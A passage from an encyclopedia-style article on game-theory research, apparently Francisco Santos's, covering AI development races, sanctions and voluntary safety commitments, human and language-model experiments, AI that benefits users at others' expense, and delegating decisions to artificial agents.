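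A small addition to the early-regime example gives an idea of the distance. Let a disaster cost outsiders an amount *E* for each team, on the same per-round scale as the payoffs. All-UNSAFE play is then worth (1 − *p*r) × 76.5 − *p*r × *E*, and all-SAFE play is better when

*p*r > 25.5 / (76.5 + *E*)

With no harm to outsiders, this gives the original lower limit of one third. If outsiders lose as much as the team does (*E* = 76.5), the lower limit falls to 0.17, and if they lose ten times as much, it falls to 0.03. The upper limit stays near 0.78 because the harm to outsiders does not reduce the teams' own earnings, and teams still copy whoever earns more. Even moderate harm to outsiders turns much of the innovation zone into dilemma zone, where regulation is useful.

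Han and colleagues consider disasters that spread and report that their conclusions hold, but in that version the disaster spreads only to the other competitor. When an UNSAFE team fails, a SAFE rival loses up to all of its payoff, but that payoff is only 1.8 in the early regime, so the loss is small. In the table, an UNSAFE team is also unaffected when another UNSAFE team fails. If either team's disaster ruined both, and the two risks were independent, the dilemma zone would run from about 0.18 to 0.70.

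The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from a shared hazard instead. In their 2026 model, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms choose how fast to advance while a disaster threatens both. The firms can race endlessly when the risk is low but not when it is high, a pattern similar to the AI race model's. Restraint is harder for them if they can hide what their systems can do.

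The lower limit also depends on counting payoffs per round. Over a whole race in the example, two SAFE teams earn 5,100 each and two UNSAFE teams earn (1 − *p*r) × 5,100 each, because both pairs divide the same prize. By this count, two UNSAFE teams do worse than two SAFE teams at any risk above zero, and the dilemma zone runs from zero to about 0.66. Counting per round makes sense if a team that finishes early can immediately start another race of equal value. It makes less sense for a prize that can be won only once, such as lasting dominance of a field.

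Other assumptions favour SAFE play. A careful team in the model never causes a disaster. If careful teams failed 10% of the time, the lower limit in the example would rise from 0.33 to 0.40. Another assumption is that teams can gain speed only by skipping safety. Real developers also differ in staff, money and computing power, so a well-funded careful team may outrun a careless one. Regulators therefore could not use this model to tell from a company's speed alone whether it had cut corners.

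*To Regulate or Not* presents its model as a baseline for further work. Santos and his co-authors checked that the early-regime zones persist when the strength of imitation changes, when conditionally safe teams are absent, or when an exposed team loses its income in all later rounds too. They acknowledge that UNSAFE conduct might lengthen a race, for instance by damaging trust in AI, and that general AI would probably require the results of several races. The published title calls the race "idealised", where the preprint had "the race for AI supremacy". The abstract adds that a race may start simply because people believe there is one.

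In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Santos's co-authors describe hundreds of separate races, some for digital marketing tools and others for military systems. On this view, a regulator would have to work out which zone each race falls in before acting. That requires estimates of the race's length, its risk and the speed gained by skipping safety, and the co-authors had turned to theory because such data were hard to get.

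### Tests with people

Han has since led another project funded by the Future of Life Institute, starting in May 2023. It aims to test theoretical predictions about AI races with human participants, according to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*. Santos did not co-author *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which reports the project's main experiment so far.

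They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. SAFE moved a company forward one step and UNSAFE one and a half, and the payoffs in each round were those of the AI race model with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no detection. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end won 100 points. A winner that had played UNSAFE could lose everything. The probability of this rose with its share of UNSAFE rounds, to a maximum of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

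Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: that people would play SAFE more often at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Participants played UNSAFE about equally often at both risks. For a speed of 1.5, the 2020 analysis places 0.6 in the dilemma zone and 0.9 in the compliance zone, so behaviour should have changed markedly. However, the experiment tests this only indirectly, because its race was short, ended at a random time and put only winners at risk.

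The clearest of the other patterns was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When the companies were level and a participant had just played SAFE, the odds of switching to UNSAFE were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played UNSAFE. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played SAFE, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose UNSAFE, but this result was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for first-round choices. After a participant's own UNSAFE move, the estimated effect of being ahead was the opposite.

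Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which opens with UNSAFE and then copies the rival. When imitation is fairly strong, always playing UNSAFE does best at a maximum risk of 0.1, the new strategy at 0.6 and conditionally safe play at 0.9. The model matched the participants best when imitation was weak and random changes of strategy were more frequent. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they found the response to rivals only after their registered predictions had failed, and that the analysis does not establish cause and effect. The participants were members of the public, 44% of them South African. They played for small sums, and no disaster could harm anyone else.

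*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports the same race played by AI language models instead of people. The models tended towards extreme policies and varied less than the human players.

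## Later work on AI: incentives, commitments and delegation

In the dilemma zone of the AI race model, the teams would earn more if they all played SAFE, but UNSAFE play spreads. Santos and his co-authors then studied whether incentives, unequal networks and voluntary agreements might change this. In other papers, Santos looked at what happens when AI systems themselves take part in social dilemmas.

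### Sanctions and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; published in *PLoS ONE* in 2021) adds two kinds of team that always play SAFE. Sanctioners slow down a rival that has just played UNSAFE, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Rewarders speed up a rival that has just played SAFE, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Both lose some of their own speed in doing so.

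Suppose a sanction costs both teams the same amount of speed, *d*. If the prize is large and *d* is smaller than *s*, sanctioners are risk-dominant against UNSAFE teams when, to a close approximation,

*p*r > 1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*d*)

With an UNSAFE speed of 1.5 and no sanction, the limit is the original 0.78. A sanction of 1 lowers it to 0.60. The sanctioner then stops advancing, while the UNSAFE team slows from 1.5 to 0.5. The UNSAFE team still wins, but it needs about 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 50 per round instead of 150. A sanction of 1.5 stops both teams and lowers the limit to 0.33, which removes the dilemma zone.

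These improvements depend on counting payoffs per round. If payoffs are counted over the whole race, an UNSAFE team that a sanction only delays still collects the full prize, so the sanction deters it only if the delay itself lowers its total payoff.

Sanctions that slow the sanctioner only a little can eliminate UNSAFE play even when it would leave everyone better off. If a sanction cuts the sanctioner's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and the UNSAFE team's by 1, to 0.5, the sanctioner wins the race. In an evenly split population, sanctioners then average about 61 per round and UNSAFE teams about 39, even with no risk of disaster. Sanctioners take over, and everyone ends up with 51 instead of the 77 that all-UNSAFE play would bring. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders, which would make the loss to society smaller.

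Rewards do not have this side effect. If a reward adds *g* to the receiver's speed and takes *k* from the giver's, rewarders are risk-dominant against UNSAFE teams when

*p*r > 1 − (1 + *g* − *k*)/(3*s*)

Rewarders therefore improve on ordinary SAFE teams only if the reward adds more speed than it costs. With a gain of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the limit falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But a gain of 3 makes a SAFE team four times as fast, which is a lot to expect from a rival's help. Rewarders also stay rare, because SAFE teams that accept rewards without giving any do better. These teams displace the rewarders, UNSAFE teams displace these teams, and rewarders then displace the UNSAFE teams.

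In the dilemma zone, sanctions usually reduced UNSAFE play at least as much as rewards did, except when rewards were costly but very effective. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while a technology's risk is unknown, and that sanctions suit fields where the risk is clearly high, such as new aircraft and medical products.

### Developers on unequal networks

In the original model, every team is equally likely to race every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed the teams on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, which *Scientific Reports* published in 2022. Each link stands for a separate race between two teams, which can also copy each other. A hub, or team with many links, is thus like a company that competes in many markets.

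On a square grid, where every team has four neighbours, the results barely differed from those of a fully mixed population. On scale-free networks, UNSAFE play became much less common in the early dilemma zone, though some need for regulation remained. The effect was stronger when a team's neighbours were often neighbours of each other. In the late regime, where teams in the original model were too cautious, scale-free networks encouraged useful risk-taking. They occasionally also encouraged UNSAFE play at risk levels where SAFE play would have given the teams higher payoffs.

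These results, like the earlier ones on cooperation, depend on adding up each hub's payoffs across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of links, the results were close to those for the grid.

They also made the best-connected teams play SAFE permanently, starting with the largest hub, and observed how the others responded:

| Regime and risk | What pays the teams more | Effect of making hubs SAFE |
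|---|---|---|
| **Early, 0.5** | SAFE | UNSAFE play falls sharply, then levels off |
| **Early, 0.1** | UNSAFE | UNSAFE play falls more gradually |
| **Late, 0.3** | SAFE | One SAFE hub is usually enough to make all teams SAFE |
| **Late, 0.1** | UNSAFE | A few SAFE hubs easily suppress useful risk-taking |

In the late regime, the single hub made up only 0.1% of the population. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers, even when they are unsure how risky a race is. This is reasonable for an early race, where a mistake would sacrifice relatively little innovation, but in a long race the same measure could stop nearly all risk-taking. The measure also works only if other companies copy successful hubs, and people did not behave this way in the network experiments by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues.

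### Voluntary safety commitments

A regulator would need to know which zone a race is in to avoid over-regulation. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed a way round this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, published in *Technology in Society* in 2022. They drew on their earlier work on agreements made before a game. Before a race, each team can pledge to play SAFE. The agreement holds only if both teams pledge, and only a team that breaks it faces a sanction, so teams that refuse to pledge may play UNSAFE without penalty.

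Pledgers play SAFE with each other but UNSAFE against a team that refuses. In the running example, and leaving out any cost of pledging, two pledgers earn 51 per round each. Whenever a refuser takes part, both teams play UNSAFE and earn (1 − *p*r) × 77 each on average. Pledgers therefore do better than refusers when

51 > (1 − *p*r) × 77

This requires a risk above about one third, which is also the level above which teams get higher payoffs when all of them play SAFE than when all play UNSAFE. Refusers spread below that threshold and pledgers spread above it, without a regulator having to estimate the risk.

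Cheats pledge and then play UNSAFE. If a sanction slows both the cheat and the team imposing it by 1, cheats still have the advantage over sanctioners at risks below 0.60. If it slows the sanctioner by only 0.3, cheats lose at any risk. The simulations by Han and colleagues likewise produced cheats when sanctions were inefficient. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions. A comparison in Han's *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) shows that sanctioning all UNSAFE play also reduces innovation at low risk, whereas sanctioning broken pledges avoids this.

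Han and colleagues argue that ordinary legal contracts could secure such pledges. A contract helps only if someone can prove the breach and collect the penalty, which may be difficult when the breach is a company's failure to do safety work.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Han and colleagues wrote years before the accord and did not make this comparison, but in their model an auditor who finds a broken promise changes little unless someone can also impose a sufficient penalty. Without such a penalty, companies that signed the accord and then cut corners would have the same advantage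 as the cheats in the model.

### Machines that encourage cooperation

Before the AI race model, Santos had considered how AI might help people cooperate. In *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018) propose a field called "pro-social computing", for designing machines that encourage people to make some sacrifice to help others. The award-winning paper sets out a research programme and contains no new experiments.

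Its central idea is that a few well-designed machines could tip a large population towards cooperation. In the earlier example of a collective-risk dilemma with certain loss, cooperation spreads only if more than 12% of the population contributes at the start. Machines that always contributed would meet that condition if they made up 13% of the population, even if no person contributed at first.

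People may not respond as the model predicts. Paiva and colleagues discuss the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help a victim when others are watching. A machine that stepped in could set an example, but people might also treat it as one more bystander and leave it to help. Paiva and colleagues also expect others to build machines for selfish ends, such as bots that spread misinformation, so pro-social machines would have to compete with selfish ones.

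### When AI users gain at others' expense

Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2019) studied that kind of competition in *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* They assumed that an AI system already knows what its owner and everyone else want. Even then, a system that serves its owner well may harm people who do not have such a system, which they call the "societal value alignment problem".

Their simulated population has 500 members, who meet in pairs and play games with randomly generated payoffs. One player's gains come mostly from the other's losses, though the games create a small surplus on average. AI users see the true payoffs, while non-users see a distorted version. Most types of AI can also predict what a non-user will do. A non-user can copy a richer AI user only if the non-user's payoff is above 37, a quarter of the average payoff in a population without AI.

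There are four types of AI. "Selfish" AI exploits non-users as far as it can, and "Utilitarian" AI maximises the two players' combined payoff. "Nash" AI plays as a non-user would, but with accurate information. "Human Conscious" AI tracks how non-users have fared against it and how they would have fared against another non-user. If they have done worse against the AI, it picks an option that benefits them, and otherwise it picks one that benefits its owner.

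The first four rows with AI show where the population settled, and the last shows what would happen if everyone used Utilitarian AI. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone has the same:

| AI available | Share using AI | Non-users' payoff | Users' payoff | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| **All four types** | 54%, all Selfish | −104 | 370 | 0.88 |
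| **Selfish only** | 25% | 31 | 510 | 0.70 |
| **Nash only** | 60% | 38 | 229 | 0.38 |
| **Human Conscious only** | 40% | 172 | 168 | 0.15 |
| **Utilitarian for everyone** | 100% | – | 378 | 0.08 |

With all four types available, the average payoff is about 152, only slightly more than the 149 without AI. Almost everything the users gain therefore comes from non-users, who soon become too poor to adopt AI themselves. Users would be slightly better off if everyone had Utilitarian AI, but this is unstable because anyone who gives it up can exploit those who keep it. Of the stable outcomes in which AI has a price, only the one with Human Conscious AI leaves both groups better off than they were without AI, and it requires Selfish AI to be unavailable.

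Free access removes most of the inequality. Everyone then adopts AI, mostly the Selfish type, and the average payoff is 150, about the same as without AI. But Fernandes and colleagues found that when people cooperate only with their own group, AI that helps everyone make fewer mistakes benefits the larger group more. If the majority makes up 75% of the population and both groups make mistakes equally often, majority members gain two thirds more from AI than minority members.

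In the model, AI users have better information from the start, so it cannot show how large their advantage would be in practice. Its clearest result is that buyers may prefer an AI system that harms others even when a less harmful one would also benefit them.

### Delegating decisions to artificial agents

Santos's more recent work on AI deals mainly with people who let machines act for them. His publications page at Instituto Superior Técnico lists no paper on AI races after 2022, and its four entries for 2025 include an experiment on delegation.

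That experiment followed an earlier one by Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Participants played in groups of six. Each began with 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, its members had a 90% chance of losing what they had left. The agents followed a few simple rules, such as "contribute 4 if the others gave less than 10". These are the results:

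| Who made the decisions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| **The participants themselves** | 12 | 66.7% |
| **Agents that participants chose from five types** | 15 | 86.7% |
| **Agents that participants customised** | 8 | 87.5% |
| **Three people and three agents together** | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment. Participants who delegated decided before they saw what others did, so they could not stop contributing out of anger or fear. But the experiment had few groups. In the two delegation treatments, 20 of 23 groups reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 groups whose members played for themselves. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of delegation would still occur by chance about one time in six.

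Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, though those who had customised their agent were more willing to delegate again. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of participants thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a less favourable result. The 460 participants played in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss after a failure. Some participants played for themselves and others programmed an agent, which they could not change during a game. In each of these treatments, some could choose among three contributions per round (0, 2 or 4) and others among five (0 to 4). All groups then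 played a second game that they had not expected, and participants could reprogram their agents before it.

In the first game, 84% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target (37 of 44), but only 59% of those that delegated did (42 of 71). The difference was clearest with five options, where 91% of the groups playing for themselves succeeded in both games, compared with around half of those that delegated. With three options, the success rates did not differ significantly.

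With three options, delegating groups contributed more on average than groups whose members played for themselves, and with five they contributed about the same. But their totals varied widely, so some groups contributed far more than needed while others fell short. People who played for themselves could see how much was missing and adjust, whereas an agent could only follow its instructions. In the second game, delegating groups with three options contributed 79.9 on average, almost exactly the target, but many of them still fell below it.

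Delegation helped people recover from failure. Members of delegating groups that had failed the first game contributed more in the second. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, and were less likely to reach the target.

Terrucha and colleagues give several possible reasons for the difference from 2022, including the smaller groups, the wider choice of contributions and the lower risk. At a risk of 50%, a member who pays a fair share keeps 20 units, while one whose group pays nothing has an even chance of keeping 40, which also averages 20. At 90%, paying nothing yields an average of only 4. Chance may also have contributed to the 2022 result. Together, the two experiments give no general reason to expect that delegating to agents will help groups reach a shared target.

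### Views on AI risk and regulation

Fernandes, Santos and Lopes say in the discussion of their 2019 paper that "some regulation is needed". They want rules that require AI systems to benefit their owners without harming non-users, and strict proof that a system will follow these rules even if it improves itself. They also suggest that AI systems should not be able to adopt their users' prejudices. As alternatives to purely legal measures, they mention reputation systems that reward people for using considerate AI.

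The AI race papers that Santos co-wrote place more emphasis on the risk that regulation could suppress useful innovation. Much of the difference arises because their models count only the interests of developers, whereas Fernandes and colleagues count those of people who do not use AI. Paiva and colleagues (2018) also ask whether increasingly autonomous technology weakens people's sense of responsibility for one another, and they link the rise of the technology giants to greater inequality.

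Santos shares responsibility for all these statements with his co-authors, but some of them have also made public statements without him. Some of them wrote the article in The Conversation about developers who ignore safety, which mentions Santos only as a colleague, so its recommendations are theirs. Pereira signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The papers on AI races that he wrote with Santos discuss incentives and agreements instead of a pause.
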